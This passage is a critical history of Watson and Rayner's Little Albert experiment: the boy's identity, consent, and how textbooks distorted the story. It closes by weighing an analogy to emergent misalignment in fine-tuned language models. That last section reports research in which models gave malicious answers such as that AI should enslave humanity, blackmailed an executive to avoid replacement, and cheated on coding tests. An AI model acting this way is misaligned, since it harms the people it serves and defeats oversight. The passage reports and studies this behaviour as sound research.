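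The pet counts somewhat against the idea that Barger had feared dogs continuously since infancy, though a child may live with a dog he did not choose. His own explanation isn't reliable evidence either. He did not know that he had spent his first year in a hospital, so he could not have named the experiment as a cause even if it was one. People also tend to look for a memorable event to explain a dislike, and may pick the wrong one.

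Barger's dislike of dogs and barking supports neither Watson and Rayner's prediction nor the view that their conditioning failed. Many people who never took part in an experiment dislike them too, and researchers could learn something from his case only if they knew how often other children from the same nursery grew up with a similar aversion. A lifelong love of dogs would not have shown that the conditioning failed, because he could have learned to fear the rat in February 1920 and lost the fear within a year.

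There is no clear sign of wider harm. Parthree remembered an easy-going man who liked reading, sang well and worked for several years as an airline salesman. She had heard that he once had a nervous breakdown, but that was around the time of a failed business and a divorce. He and his former wife stayed close friends.

Little can be learned from Merritte's life, which was short and poorly documented. Beck and colleagues found no family stories about him fearing furry things or loud noises. He died on 10 May 1925, and his relatives believed he had never learned to walk.

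### Did Watson hide an illness?

Fridlund and colleagues argued that Watson probably knew he was frightening a brain-damaged baby and lied when he called Albert healthy. Watson presented himself as an expert on infants and saw Albert at least nine times. His laboratory was next to a hospital with leading specialists in hydrocephalus, and he could presumably have read the baby's medical file. A lie would have protected him from charges of cruelty and let him present his results as true of children in general.

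Fridlund and his colleagues admitted that the evidence was circumstantial. The medical file does not mention Watson, and no surviving letter shows that he knew of any illness. Watson burned his papers late in life. Even so, Fridlund told the magazine *Monitor on Psychology* that the conclusion that Watson had deliberately misrepresented Albert's health was "nearly inescapable".

The accusation depends on Merritte being Albert. If he was, it is hard to believe that Watson did not notice his illness, and Fridlund and colleagues thought it "strains credulity" that nobody at the hospital would have mentioned it to him. But as Digdon and colleagues point out, this is also a reason to doubt the identification. A simpler explanation is that Albert did not have such an illness.

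Powell and colleagues add that scientists in the 1920s already regarded misreporting as a serious offence. Watson also distributed a film in which people from the hospital could have recognized the child. Misreporting would have been a large risk for little gain, since the nursery had healthier babies. Fridlund and colleagues answer that an unresponsive baby suited Watson because a calm baseline would make any later fear stand out. But Watson said none of the wet nurses' babies feared animals, so he did not need a sick one.

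Barger is the more likely candidate, so the charge of fraud has little support. Watson can still be accused of carelessness, because he changed details of the experiment from one account to the next.

### Consent

Other ethical objections apply whichever boy was Albert. Beck and colleagues did not know why his mother allowed the tests, but thought she may have been paid. In January 1920 Watson complained to the university's president that paying mothers a dollar a visit strained his budget. That was about $12 in 2009 money, and may have mattered to a young woman who supported herself and a baby by selling her milk.

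Albert's mother was also in a poor position to refuse. Both candidates' mothers lived and worked at the hospital and had given birth outside marriage. Fridlund and colleagues wrote that people generally looked down on wet nurses as "fallen women", and doubted that Watson would have used a banker's child in the same way. Arvilla Merritte also depended on the hospital for her son's expensive treatment. Pearl Barger did not have a seriously ill child, but she was only 16 when the census taker recorded her.

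Fridlund and colleagues conclude that voluntary consent in the modern sense was impossible in this setting. That may be too strong, because both mothers defied or surprised the hospital by leaving when they chose. But refusing a professor while still employed by the hospital would have been harder than leaving, and a mother could not have weighed the risk of a lasting fear unless someone had explained it to her.

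The experiment was not unusual for its time. The American Psychological Association had no formal code of ethics until 1953. Fridlund and colleagues describe much more dangerous research on children, including a Boston doctor who performed spinal punctures on more than 45 sick infants in 1896 only to study the procedure. His work and later experiments like it drew public protests but no official censure. Beck and colleagues found no sign of an outcry when the Albert study appeared.

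Modern discussions of research ethics usually start with the Nuremberg Code, which judges set out in 1947 in their verdict on Nazi doctors. Mead Jasperse and Kelly list its ten principles, which include voluntary consent, no unnecessary suffering, and the participant's freedom to stop. Albert had no such freedom, since the experimenters showed him the rat again five days after he had fled from it.

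### A fear left in place

Watson and Rayner also let Albert leave without trying to remove the fear they believed they had created. Beck and Irons (2011), in *Looking back*, accept that Watson and Rayner originally planned to treat him. If they knew a month ahead that he was leaving, they could have begun treatment during his weekly visits to the laboratory. But treatment would have spoiled their measurement of how long the fear lasted, and they put that question ahead of his recovery.

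If the staff's note about Pearl Barger's sudden decision to leave is accurate, the departure may have surprised Watson and Rayner after all. That would only partly excuse them, because they could have chosen a method of treatment before the first pairing or kept the mother's address to offer help later.

The harm Watson and Rayner did depends on how strong Albert's fear was. Judging by the notes, it seems to have been a mild and fading wariness, which he may soon have lost at home. But they believed that such reactions could persist for life, so by their own view they took a serious risk, which a mild outcome does not justify.

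In 1928 Watson argued that such experiments were not cruel if they helped people to understand fear, and would be "worth all they cost" if they led to a method for removing it. Mary Cover Jones's work with Peter gives this defence some support, because she developed treatments under Watson's guidance. But the children she worked with were already afraid, so it is doubtful that anyone needed to frighten Albert first. The benefits also went to other people. Mead Jasperse and Kelly regard the study as a warning about research that could harm vulnerable people without directly benefiting them.

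## How psychologists retold the experiment

Judging by the notes, Albert became wary of a rat for a few weeks. Many students have learned a more dramatic story, in which Watson gave a baby a lasting phobia of everything white and furry. In 2009 Beck and colleagues still counted the experiment among the studies textbook authors cite most often, despite its weak methods. Its reputation grew partly because people changed the story as they retold it, and Watson was among the first who did.

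### Watson's own versions

When Watson and Watson described the experiment to general readers in 1921, they reprinted the notes from when Albert was 11 months 3 days to 11 months 15 days old almost word for word. They left out the session at 11 months 20 days, when Albert reacted more weakly and the experimenters paired the rabbit and the dog directly with the noise.

Watson and Watson wrote that the fear had spread to other objects immediately and "without any additional experience" of them. This was true of the first transfer tests. But they also wrote that the same objects still produced the transferred reactions thirty days later, ignoring the direct pairings with the noise in between. Nor had they retested all the same objects, since the notes for the last day include no test with cotton wool or anyone's hair.

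Watson and Watson also guessed more boldly than in 1920, suggesting that "one or two" pairings might be enough to teach a child a fear if the noise were louder and the child more delicate. Nobody had tested such a child, but later writers gave similar numbers for Albert himself.

Watson and Watson did warn, in a footnote on the article's first page, that they had left the work at Johns Hopkins so incomplete that "verified conclusions are not possible". But in the main text they called the notes on Albert "most convincing". They also assured readers that they had worked with more than five hundred infants without "the slightest temporary or permanent mishap", yet later argued that fears like Albert's are "permanently impressed upon the growing child". If they were right about that, they had harmed at least one of those infants, Albert himself.

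According to Harris, Watson always cited this version in his later writing, which included dozens of magazine articles and the book *Behaviorism* (1924). In *Psychological Care of Infant and Child* (1928), he made a different omission by starting the story with the pairing of the rabbit and the noise, apparently the one at 11 months 20 days. A reader would think that Albert's fear of the rat a month later had spread from the rabbit, though Albert had heard the bar struck nine times with the rat present. Watson may only have wanted a shorter story, but both omissions made transfer look stronger than it was.

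People close to Watson also got details wrong. In her 1924 account of Peter, Mary Cover Jones listed a "white rabbit" among the things Albert had feared, though the rabbit in Watson's film is brown or grey. She added that his fear had not spread to his blocks or to other objects very unlike the rat, but of these, the notes record a deliberate test only of the blocks.

### What textbook authors added

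Harris came across the problem in 1978, when he read the 1920 paper for a graduate seminar. He recalled in 2011 that he was upset to find he had taught first-year students a false version the previous semester. Following his department's required textbook, he had told them that Albert learned to fear a white rabbit and that the fear then spread to a white rat.

Harris and a student surveyed textbooks of general, developmental and abnormal psychology. Harris found some completely accurate accounts, but most contained errors. Some were small, such as the wrong age for Albert or a misspelling of Rayner's name. Others changed the result by adding invented fears, including fears of a cat, a fur muff, a man's beard, a white furry glove, an aunt who wore fur and, in a 1948 textbook by Boring, Langfeld and Weld, a teddy bear.

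Some authors also made up a cure. Harris names three textbooks, published between 1965 and 1970, whose authors claimed that Watson had removed Albert's fear. He notes that some accounts described the treatment in detail. Watson and Rayner had written that they never got the chance to try to remove the fear.

Cornwell and Hobbs, who had published a similar review in 1976, suggested that authors relied too much on other people's summaries, or wanted to make Watson look better and the study more believable. That wish would explain the invented cures, and why no textbook in Harris's survey mentioned that Watson had known in advance when Albert would leave.

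Harris thought many of the invented objects came from theory. In the popular version of learning theory, a learned response spreads along a simple dimension such as colour, so an animal trained with something white should react to other white things. A white rabbit and a white glove illustrate this rule much better than a dark rabbit and a black coat. Some authors stated that Albert feared everything white and furry, apparently reporting what the theory predicted as a finding.

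The errors did not build up steadily over time. A 1921 textbook by Smith and Guthrie, published within about a year of the original paper, already included objects that were not in the experiment. Robert Woodworth wrote in the 1934 edition of his textbook that Albert first learned to fear a rabbit, and corrected this to a rat in the 1940 edition. But he also became less critical of Watson's theory in 1940, and added that the fear had transferred to similar objects. Harris concluded that authors' opinions of behaviourism influenced how they told the story.

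Harris called his survey selective and did not count how many accounts were right or wrong. The survey is good evidence of the kinds of errors authors made, but it can't be used to estimate how often they made them.

### Little Albert against Little Hans

In the 1950s and 1960s, the founders of behaviour therapy used the experiment against psychoanalysis. They treated phobias with methods based on research into learning, and they needed an explanation of how phobias begin. Freud had offered one in the case of Little Hans, whose fear of horses he traced to the boy's feelings about his parents.

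In a 1960 critique of the Hans case, Joseph Wolpe and Stanley Rachman argued that any neutral thing present when a person is frightened can later evoke fear by itself. As Harris recounts, they cited Albert as evidence that a single experience can cause a phobia. But Watson and Rayner paired the rat with a loud noise seven times over two sessions before Albert fled from it.

Hans Eysenck, another leading behaviour therapist, wrote in the same year that Albert had developed a phobia of white rats "and indeed for all furry animals", though Watson and Rayner had tested him after the training with only one rat, one rabbit and one dog. In 1965 Eysenck expanded the story in a chapter called "Little Hans or Little Albert?", in which he mocked psychoanalysts for relying on distorted folklore. Harris found that Eysenck had described Albert as an orphan who was fond of white rats and often played with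 them, until the noise gave him "a severe rat phobia". In fact, Albert's mother worked at the hospital, and he first met the rat in Watson's tests.

Some behaviour therapists were more sceptical. In a 1980 lecture, translated into English as *Behaviour Therapy and Behaviour Modification Background and Development* (2018), Eelen said that the experiment was still the main model of how phobias begin but that its importance had been "greatly exaggerated". He also complained that people overlooked the failed attempts to repeat it, though most of the noises in those studies had not frightened the children.

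Eelen made a better objection when he discussed a study by Ayllon and colleagues, who gave a psychiatric patient cigarettes for holding a broom until she carried it everywhere. Two psychiatrists who did not know this then watched her through a one-way screen, and one interpreted the broom as a phallic symbol. Ayllon and colleagues concluded that nobody needed to look for the causes of psychotic symptoms in obscure mental conflicts. Watson and Rayner's joke about the analyst and the sealskin coat relies on the same reasoning. Eelen called this reasoning a fallacy, because a cause that produces a symptom in one situation need not produce it in every patient. He added that curing a fear with a method based on learning does not show that the patient learned the fear.

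### Seligman's version

Wolpe's account implied that people could learn to fear almost anything. In 1971 Seligman used the same experiment to support his preparedness hypothesis, which holds that people learn some fears more easily than others. Albert fit the hypothesis only if he learned his fear of a furry animal quickly and lost it slowly. Harris identified several places where Seligman's version fits the hypothesis better than the notes do.

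Seligman wrote that the conditioning took two trials, but it took seven. He may have been thinking of the first session, which had two. He also wrote that such a fear does not extinguish readily, though Albert's reaction to the rat was much weaker within ten days. Seligman thought Watson himself "probably did not" become unpleasant to Albert, though the notes describe the boy as "completely negative" to Watson's hair.

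Seligman also contrasted Albert with English's child and the wooden duck. He described English's noise as startling, which would make the duck the reason for the failure. But English had written that the child only once had "what might be called a worried look".

Harris found it ironic that Seligman attacked the older theory by repeating its supporters' exaggerated account of Albert. Both Wolpe and Seligman needed Albert's fear to be strong, Wolpe to show that a harmless object can become terrifying and Seligman to show that furry objects become so especially easily. The experiment could not show which of them was right, because Watson and Rayner never tried to condition Albert to fear something without fur.

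Harris, following the historian Franz Samelson, called the retold experiment an origin myth, a story that gives a new theory a respectable past. He did not accuse anyone of fraud. Teachers want a vivid example and a sense of tradition, and a simple story about a baby and a rat provides both.

### Recent accounts beside the notes

Textbooks also contain errors about other topics. Ferguson and colleagues (2016) examined 24 leading introductory psychology textbooks and found numerous factual errors, including scientific urban legends presented as true. Cihon (2020), in *What Happened to Little Albert*, complained that some authors had not updated their books as historians and scientists corrected misconceptions, and that instructors were still teaching those misconceptions.

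Four recent accounts of the Little Albert experiment vary widely in accuracy. Lumen Learning's *Processes in Classical Conditioning* is part of an online textbook, Simply Psychology is a guide for students, and EBSCO's *little albert study* is a reference entry. *Exposure Therapy for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Markowitz and Fanselow, 2020) is a scientific review that uses the experiment to introduce fear conditioning. The table compares some statements from the four accounts with what Watson and Rayner recorded.

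| Account | Statement | Watson and Rayner's record |
|---|---|---|
| Simply Psychology | Albert was nine months old when he came to fear the rat | He was 11 months 3 days old at the first pairing |
| Lumen Learning | Watson conditioned Albert to fear the baseline objects, a list that includes the monkey, masks and cotton wool | They struck the bar only with the rat, the rabbit and the dog |
| Lumen Learning | The noise came each time Albert touched the rat | True on the first day; in the lecture room it came as they presented the rat |
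| Lumen Learning | The experiment ended because Albert's mother moved away | He left on the day of the last test, and they had expected him to leave |
| Markowitz and Fanselow | Albert feared "other white fluffy objects" | He cried at the rabbit and the sealskin coat; cotton wool troubled him less |
| Markowitz and Fanselow | His fear might have stopped if he had repeatedly seen the rat without the noise | He saw it alone 12 times before the month's break, between pairings, and his reaction weakened |
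| EBSCO | Watson also tried to condition Albert directly to fear the rabbit and the dog | Correct |
| EBSCO | Albert reacted only slightly to the rat, rabbit and dog in a different room | The reaction to the rabbit was slight, but the dog made him cry |

Lumen Learning's page also names Albert's mother as Arvilla Merritte and gives his real name as Douglas Merritte. It does not mention Albert Barger, the more likely candidate. It does, however, direct students to Watson's film and ask whether they would have reached the same conclusions as the researchers. A student who watches the film carefully may well doubt the page's statement that Watson "had succeeded" in conditioning a fear.

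Markowitz and Fanselow's mistake about white objects matters little to their argument about treating post-traumatic stress. But their review contains a good reason to doubt their simple account of Albert. They report that rodents that have suffered severe stress react with exaggerated fear to harmless things, and they argue that part of a patient's fear may likewise come from sensitization rather than a learned association. They did not apply this to Albert, although he had repeatedly heard a frightening noise.

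EBSCO's entry is fair and does not repeat Watson's 1921 omission. Its error about the dog probably comes from Harris, the best-known critic of the retellings, who made the same mistake in his 1979 summary. In his 2011 essay, Harris also called the Harriet Lane Home an orphanage, when it was a children's hospital.

### Why Harris stopped correcting textbooks

After his survey, Harris tried to make textbook authors tell the story accurately. He had traced a copy of Watson's film to the University of Michigan, where it was in an unmarked box under a stairwell. According to his 2011 essay, when publishers asked him for a still from the film, he required them to send him the draft of their account, and he complained about the errors he found.

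New errors kept appearing. Textbooks from 1992 and 1993 described Albert as already used to petting a tame rat, or described the laboratory rat as a pet. Harris thought the textbook writers did not want to challenge students' belief that an ordinary rat would frighten a baby even without conditioning. Watson's baseline tests were meant to challenge that belief.

Harris also learned that an author could accept a correction and still mislead readers. One author added "presumably" to the claim that Albert had developed a phobia, which made the sentence defensible but left readers with the same impression. To prevent this, Harris would have had to argue over single words and rewrite much of each book.

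The images Harris supplied also led to new mistakes. He provided a picture of Watson in the Santa Claus mask for a 1989 textbook, and the published caption described it as a clown mask and an example of the "white furry objects" that Albert feared. He lent the film for a television series presented by the psychologist Philip Zimbardo. The producers used a few seconds of a little girl who had come to the laboratory already afraid of an animal and presented her as a second child whom Watson had conditioned, although Watson's caption made clear that he had not created her fear.

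Harris eventually decided that he had paid too much attention to factual details, such as the exact colour of the rabbit, and that it was more interesting to ask why psychologists liked the story. He thought it appealed to them because it suggested that they could impose order on a confusing world and that their authority came from data. For the same reason, he argued, they preferred a tidy version of Peter's treatment, in which conditioning explained his fear and removed it. That version leaves out that Peter's sister had died, his father was unemployed, and his mother cried often and threatened him with abduction to make him behave.

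This is a good reason for historians to study the errors but a weaker one for teachers to tolerate them, because a student who reads that Albert feared white things will learn something false about how fear spreads. Corrections seem to have had some effect. Harris found that the invented cure had largely disappeared from textbooks by the mid-1980s, and thought his article might have helped. Some authors wrote instead that Albert's mother had prevented the treatment by taking him away, but others began to mention that Watson had wasted his last month with the boy.

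Harris treated the search for Albert's identity as another retelling. Once Albert had a name and a grave, people could mourn him as a victim of science, and Harris thought this explained much of the public interest in Douglas Merritte. In *Little Albert's alleged neurological impairment*, Digdon, Powell and Harris (2014) similarly asked what the story of a brain-damaged Albert might reveal about psychology today.

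### A place in the history of treatment

The experiment may still deserve its place in textbooks because of the research that followed it. Lewon and Domjan describe it as early translational research, which tests a laboratory finding in a more natural setting. They link it to Mary Cover Jones's work with frightened children, and link her work to Wolpe's systematic desensitization and modern exposure therapy. According to Markowitz and Fanselow, patients treated with Wolpe's method learn to relax deeply and then imagine something that makes them anxious.

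This line of descent is real, but there were others. According to Eelen, Wolpe's experiments were directly inspired by Jules Masserman's research on cats, which Masserman had described in psychoanalytic terms. Harris adds that Watson's behaviourism was more successful with the public than among academics, and that other versions of behaviourism dominated American psychology by the late 1930s.

The study's value as a starting point does not depend on how frightened Albert was. Jones treated Peter without knowing how his fear had begun, and Bregman had good reason to test more infants whether or not Watson and Rayner were right about Albert. Lewon and Domjan write only that Watson and Rayner "reported" a conditioned fear, which credits them with the attempt without claiming that it succeeded.

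## What the experiment can support in claims about trained AI systems

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of human writing. Its developers can then change its behaviour by *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on unsafe computer code also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this *emergent misalignment*, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears in a language model after fine-tuning on a narrow task. This may seem similar to what happened with Albert, who was frightened with a rat and then shrank from a rabbit.

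### The argument from analogy

An argument from Albert to AI needs four premises:

1. Training gave Albert a lasting disposition.
2. The disposition spread beyond the object used in training.
3. It spread most to the things that were most similar to that object.
4. Training an AI system works in a relevantly similar way.

If all four are true, narrow training should give an AI system broad and lasting tendencies that are strongest in situations resembling the training. This is a reconstruction of a comparison that comes easily to mind, not a particular author's position. Researchers who study emergent misalignment base their arguments on experiments on the models themselves.

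*The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) describes one of its tests on a language model as "fear conditioning", but the test resembles Watson's procedure mostly in name. The model carried a memory of danger in an abandoned warehouse district and then continued stories set elsewhere, such as on a quiet street after sunset or in a sunny marketplace. The researchers created the emotional part of this memory by putting a pattern back into the model's internal activity, not by training the model with pairings of a harmless thing and a frightening one.

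### How far Albert supports the premises

The first premise holds only in a weak form, because Albert's wariness of the rat had faded by the last test.

Albert's reactions to the rabbit and the dog give the second premise some support, though the clangs may only have made him jumpy in general. Broad bad behaviour in an AI would be a problem under either explanation, but the two lead to different predictions. If Albert was only jumpy, the spread of his fear need not have followed similarity at all, and the third premise would be false even though the second was true.

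Albert's reactions do not support the third premise, since the rabbit upset him more than the rat did. A defender of the analogy would do better to cite the later experiments with rings and faces, which support the premise for people.

The fourth premise is a claim about AI, so no evidence about Albert can support it. Testing it requires experiments on AI systems, and the most useful ones would train a system narrowly and see what else changes. Those experiments would answer the original question directly, so anyone with good evidence for the fourth premise would have little need to cite the Albert experiment.

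Similar behaviour is also weak evidence of similar learning. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) illustrates this with an experiment in which Olsson and Phelps taught people to fear a face in three ways. Some received a shock after seeing the face, some watched another person receive one, and some were only told that a shock would follow. All three groups responded alike when they could see the face clearly. When it appeared too briefly to notice, those who had only been told about the shock no longer responded.

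Schulz and Scheuber propose three requirements for claiming that a machine's state matches a human psychiatric process. The machine's history must have caused the change in its state, only a process shared with people can explain that change, and the results must fit one theory of the process better than competing theories. None of the 43 studies they examined, which applied psychiatric terms to machines or produced comparable states in them, met all three requirements. They wrote the requirements for psychiatry, but these also suit a claim that AI systems learn as Albert did.

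### Betley's experiment with insecure code

Betley and colleagues discovered the effect by accident. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the training set contained 6,000 requests for help with Python programming, each with an answer that included a security flaw. Fine-tuning adjusts a model's weights, the numbers inside it, to make it more likely to produce answers like those in the examples.

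Nature Asia's *人工知能:整合性のとれていない大規模言語モデルはタスク間で悪影響を広げる可能性がある*, a press summary in Japanese, gives the main results for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The original model rarely wrote insecure code, while a fine-tuned version did so more than 80% of the time. On unrelated questions, the fine-tuned version gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it answered that AI should enslave humanity.

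Betley and colleagues also trained comparison models. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the broad effect did not arise in models fine-tuned on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for teaching. The models trained on the teaching examples also learned to write flawed code, so that alone was not enough to cause the broad effect. It seems to have mattered that the training answers gave dangerous code to someone who had not asked for it.

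The open-ended test questions included what the model would do as ruler of the world and how someone could make money quickly. A second language model scored the answers. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the usual method, in which the scoring model rates each answer from 0 to 100 on how well it fits human values and again on how coherent it is. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 on values and above 50 on coherence, so gibberish isn't counted as misaligned.

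The choice of questions made a large difference. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the 20% figure comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. On 48 questions that they had registered in advance, the rate was 6%. This lower figure is still well above zero, and it is the better guide to how far the behaviour spread because the researchers could not choose those questions for their results.

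### The two designs side by side

The table compares this experiment with Watson and Rayner's.

| | Albert | Betley and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Reactions at almost nine months; a second test just before training, with no list of objects | The original GPT-4o, with 0% misaligned answers on the selected questions |
| Comparison group | None | Models trained on secure code, and on insecure code requested for teaching |
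| Tests free of training material | 13 of 21 presentations, nearly all of furry or fluffy things | Questions unrelated to code: 8 selected afterwards, 48 registered in advance |
| Independent scoring | None; the experimenters judged the reactions themselves | A second language model, with fixed thresholds |
| Repetition | No close repetition | Wang and colleagues, and Schreiber and Goldstein, reproduced the effect in GPT-4o |

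Researchers can copy a model exactly, so the models that Betley and colleagues trained on secure and insecure code began as the same model. No child psychologist, including Watson, could make this kind of comparison, because it would require exact copies of the same child.

The newer design has weaknesses too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) warns that the comparison models are not always clean baselines. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on secure code also made some models behave slightly worse, so they counted only the difference between the two versions. Scoring by a language model is consistent but not especially accurate. When Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared such scores with human ratings of 200 answers, the correlation was only about 0.6.

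Even so, Betley's study provides much stronger evidence than the Little Albert experiment that narrow training caused a broad change, but it does not show that anything like conditioning produced that change.

### Why the behaviour spreads

In an English press summary from Nature Asia, Betley and colleagues suggest that training a model to behave badly in one task "reinforces" that type of behaviour. The word comes from the psychology of learning, but here it describes the result without explaining it. According to the summary, how the behaviour spreads remains unclear.

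Wang and colleagues at OpenAI proposed an explanation based on characters the model had already learned from its training text. They first showed that the effect did not depend on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong advice in areas such as health, law and car maintenance, and each set made it broadly misaligned. A model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. Models trained on correct advice did not become broadly misaligned.

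They then looked for what had changed inside the models, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into components that people can often interpret. They narrowed 2.1 million components to ten that strongly affected misaligned behaviour. One of these, which they called a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made that model misaligned as well, and weakening it in the fine-tuned models reduced the misaligned behaviour. On this account, fine-tuning made the model more likely to act like a malicious character it could already imitate, rather than building one from scratch.

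In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) traced similar components to human writing. They searched a million web documents of the kind used to train language models and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This supports the idea that the model's broad misbehaviour comes from text it was trained on.

Li and colleagues dispute the persona explanation and argue that the spread follows similarity to the training data. They studied 12 combinations of six models and four sets of harmful training examples. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's internal activity for each of 822 test prompts was from its average activity for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for evil. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more evil the answer tended to be. The average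 correlation between distance and evil was −0.73, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

This is good evidence for an AI version of the third premise. It also avoids a problem in the Albert study, because Li and colleagues measured what the model treated as similar before they trained it, whereas nobody knew which objects Albert considered alike. Some caution is still necessary because they used prompts that could plausibly receive an evil answer and reported the layer of each model where the correlation was strongest, though the correlation also appeared in many other layers. For three of the four training sets, prompts close to the training data also tended to be more open-ended, which gives a model more opportunity to misbehave.

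Li and colleagues also rewrote training examples in a different format while keeping the content the same. Turning medical advice into code, for instance, made the model less misaligned, and across their tests a change of format halved the effect on average. They then took the internal pattern associated with misbehaviour in a model trained on insecure code and removed it from a model trained on bad medical advice, which became more misaligned. If every kind of harmful training strengthened the same evil character, removing that pattern should have made the second model less misaligned.

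Both explanations may be partly right, because a model could draw on characters from the text it learned from, but mainly when a question resembles its training. Li and colleagues, however, give a good reason to doubt a single internal switch.

### When the behaviour does not spread

Schreiber and Goldstein tested how common emergent misalignment is. They trained 12 openly available models on secure and insecure code, twice each with different random settings, and asked them to complete 240 sentences. Only two models, both with more than 200 billion weights, became consistently misaligned in both runs. Three others changed in only one run.

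The length of training also mattered. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped earlier with a model that had learned at least 90% of the task and showed no significant misalignment. In one run, the largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, had learned 93% of the task by step 8 of about 40, before the broader misalignment appeared.

All 12 models trained on bad medical advice, however, became misaligned, and stopping early could not prevent this without leaving much of the task unlearned. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that reckless advice to patients is already close to the harm their test measured. If so, the 100% rate overstates how far the misalignment spread beyond the training task, because a model that gives dangerous advice when asked about safety may be doing much what it was trained to do.

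Researchers also disagree about how easily the change can be undone. Wang and colleagues fully suppressed the effects of insecure code with 200 harmless examples. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to restore a model almost at once, but that much of this apparent recovery was due to differences in the length of the answers. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make the models misaligned and aligned again repeatedly.

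A single percentage can also hide what kind of behaviour has spread. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models with 13 sets of training examples and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour separately. Models with similar overall rates sometimes behaved very differently. Watson and Rayner similarly described Albert's reactions to both a mask and Watson's hair as "negative", which doesn't show whether he reacted to them in the same way.

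### Emotion-like representations

Albert's supposed disposition was fear, so the analogy might seem stronger if language models had something like it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had it write short stories about characters who felt one of 171 emotions, and averaged its internal activity for each emotion. They then subtracted what the emotions had in common, which left a pattern for each that they call an emotion vector.

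These vectors responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. A message from someone whose home was being broken into and whose phone was almost dead activated the "afraid" vector, although the message did not contain that word.

Sofroniew and colleagues then strengthened or weakened particular vectors to see whether the model's behavior changed. In one test, the model played an email assistant at a company and learned that it was about to be replaced and that the executive in charge was having an affair. Without interference, it blackmailed him in 22% of trials. When the researchers strengthened "desperate", the rate rose to 72%, and when they strengthened "calm" by the same amount, it fell to zero.

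In another test, the model had to write code for tests that no honest solution could pass. Strengthening its "desperate" activity instead of weakening it raised the rate of cheating from about 5% to about 70%. In one example, the model cheated but showed no visible desperation in what it wrote. An observer using Watson's method of watching only outward behaviour would have missed the cause.

These experiments show that emotion-like patterns inside a model can change what it does. They do not show that the model feels anything, and Sofroniew and colleagues do not claim that it does. The model appears to have acquired the patterns mostly from human writing, and the researchers altered them directly, whereas Albert's reaction supposedly came from pairing a harmless object with a fright. The researchers also found no evidence of a persistent emotional state in the assistant's internal activity,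 although a model can keep track of emotions by looking back over the conversation. The study therefore gives little support to the analogy's first premise, which requires a lasting disposition.

### What blocks a direct inference

Watson's procedure depended on Albert's unlearned reaction to the clang. Betley's experiment had no equivalent stimulus. Its examples showed the model what kind of answer to produce, and fine-tuning made such answers more likely, which is closer to copying than to being frightened.

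Some AI training uses rewards, which makes it look more like training an animal by reward and punishment. Wang and colleagues rewarded one of OpenAI's reasoning models for bad answers and again produced broad misalignment. Even this kind of training would match Albert's case poorly, unless he had learned mainly that touching the rat brought on the noise.

The amount of training also differed greatly. Albert received eleven pairings and hesitated to touch the rat after two. Betley and colleagues used 6,000 examples, and the DeepSeek run that could have stopped at step 8 had already trained the model on about 1,000 examples by then. We can't assume that a rule about how fast or how widely learning spreads in one case holds in the other.

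The largest difference between Albert and a language model is what each had learned beforehand. Albert had spent his eleven months in a hospital and could not read. A language model has been trained on stories about villains, arguments about AI taking over the world, and descriptions of how frightened people behave. When it generates a statement that AI should enslave humanity, it may be continuing a familiar kind of story. Albert did not know how a conditioned child was supposed to act, so such knowledge could not explain why he cried at the rabbit.

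To test how much reading alone can explain, Schulz and Scheuber propose giving an untrained copy of the model the same examples to read, without changing its weights, and checking whether it behaves like the trained one. None of the studies they examined had made this comparison. A 2025 experiment by Afonin and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein describe, came close. Models that only read examples of bad medical or security advice gave misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time, but examples of insecure code had no such effect. For code, fine-tuning may therefore do something that reading does not, although a model may also fail to use what it reads.

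### A modest use of Albert

The Albert experiment can still suggest questions about AI, but the answers must come from experiments on AI. One question is whether an unwanted behaviour is gone or has only stopped appearing in the usual tests. Mary Cover Jones saw fears return in children who had seemed cured. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a similar result from Dubiński and colleagues, who studied three remedies for misaligned models. The remedies reduced the bad behaviour, but it could reappear in particular contexts, including some harmless ones. Jones's observations are a good reason to test a model in more than one setting, though they do not explain this result.

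The experiment is more useful as a warning about method. Watson and Rayner tested Albert mostly with furry things. Researchers risk a similar mistake if they ask a model mainly about ruling the world or getting rich quickly, because those questions invite sinister answers. Researchers also need to test ordinary requests, some close to the training and some far from it, chosen before they see the results.
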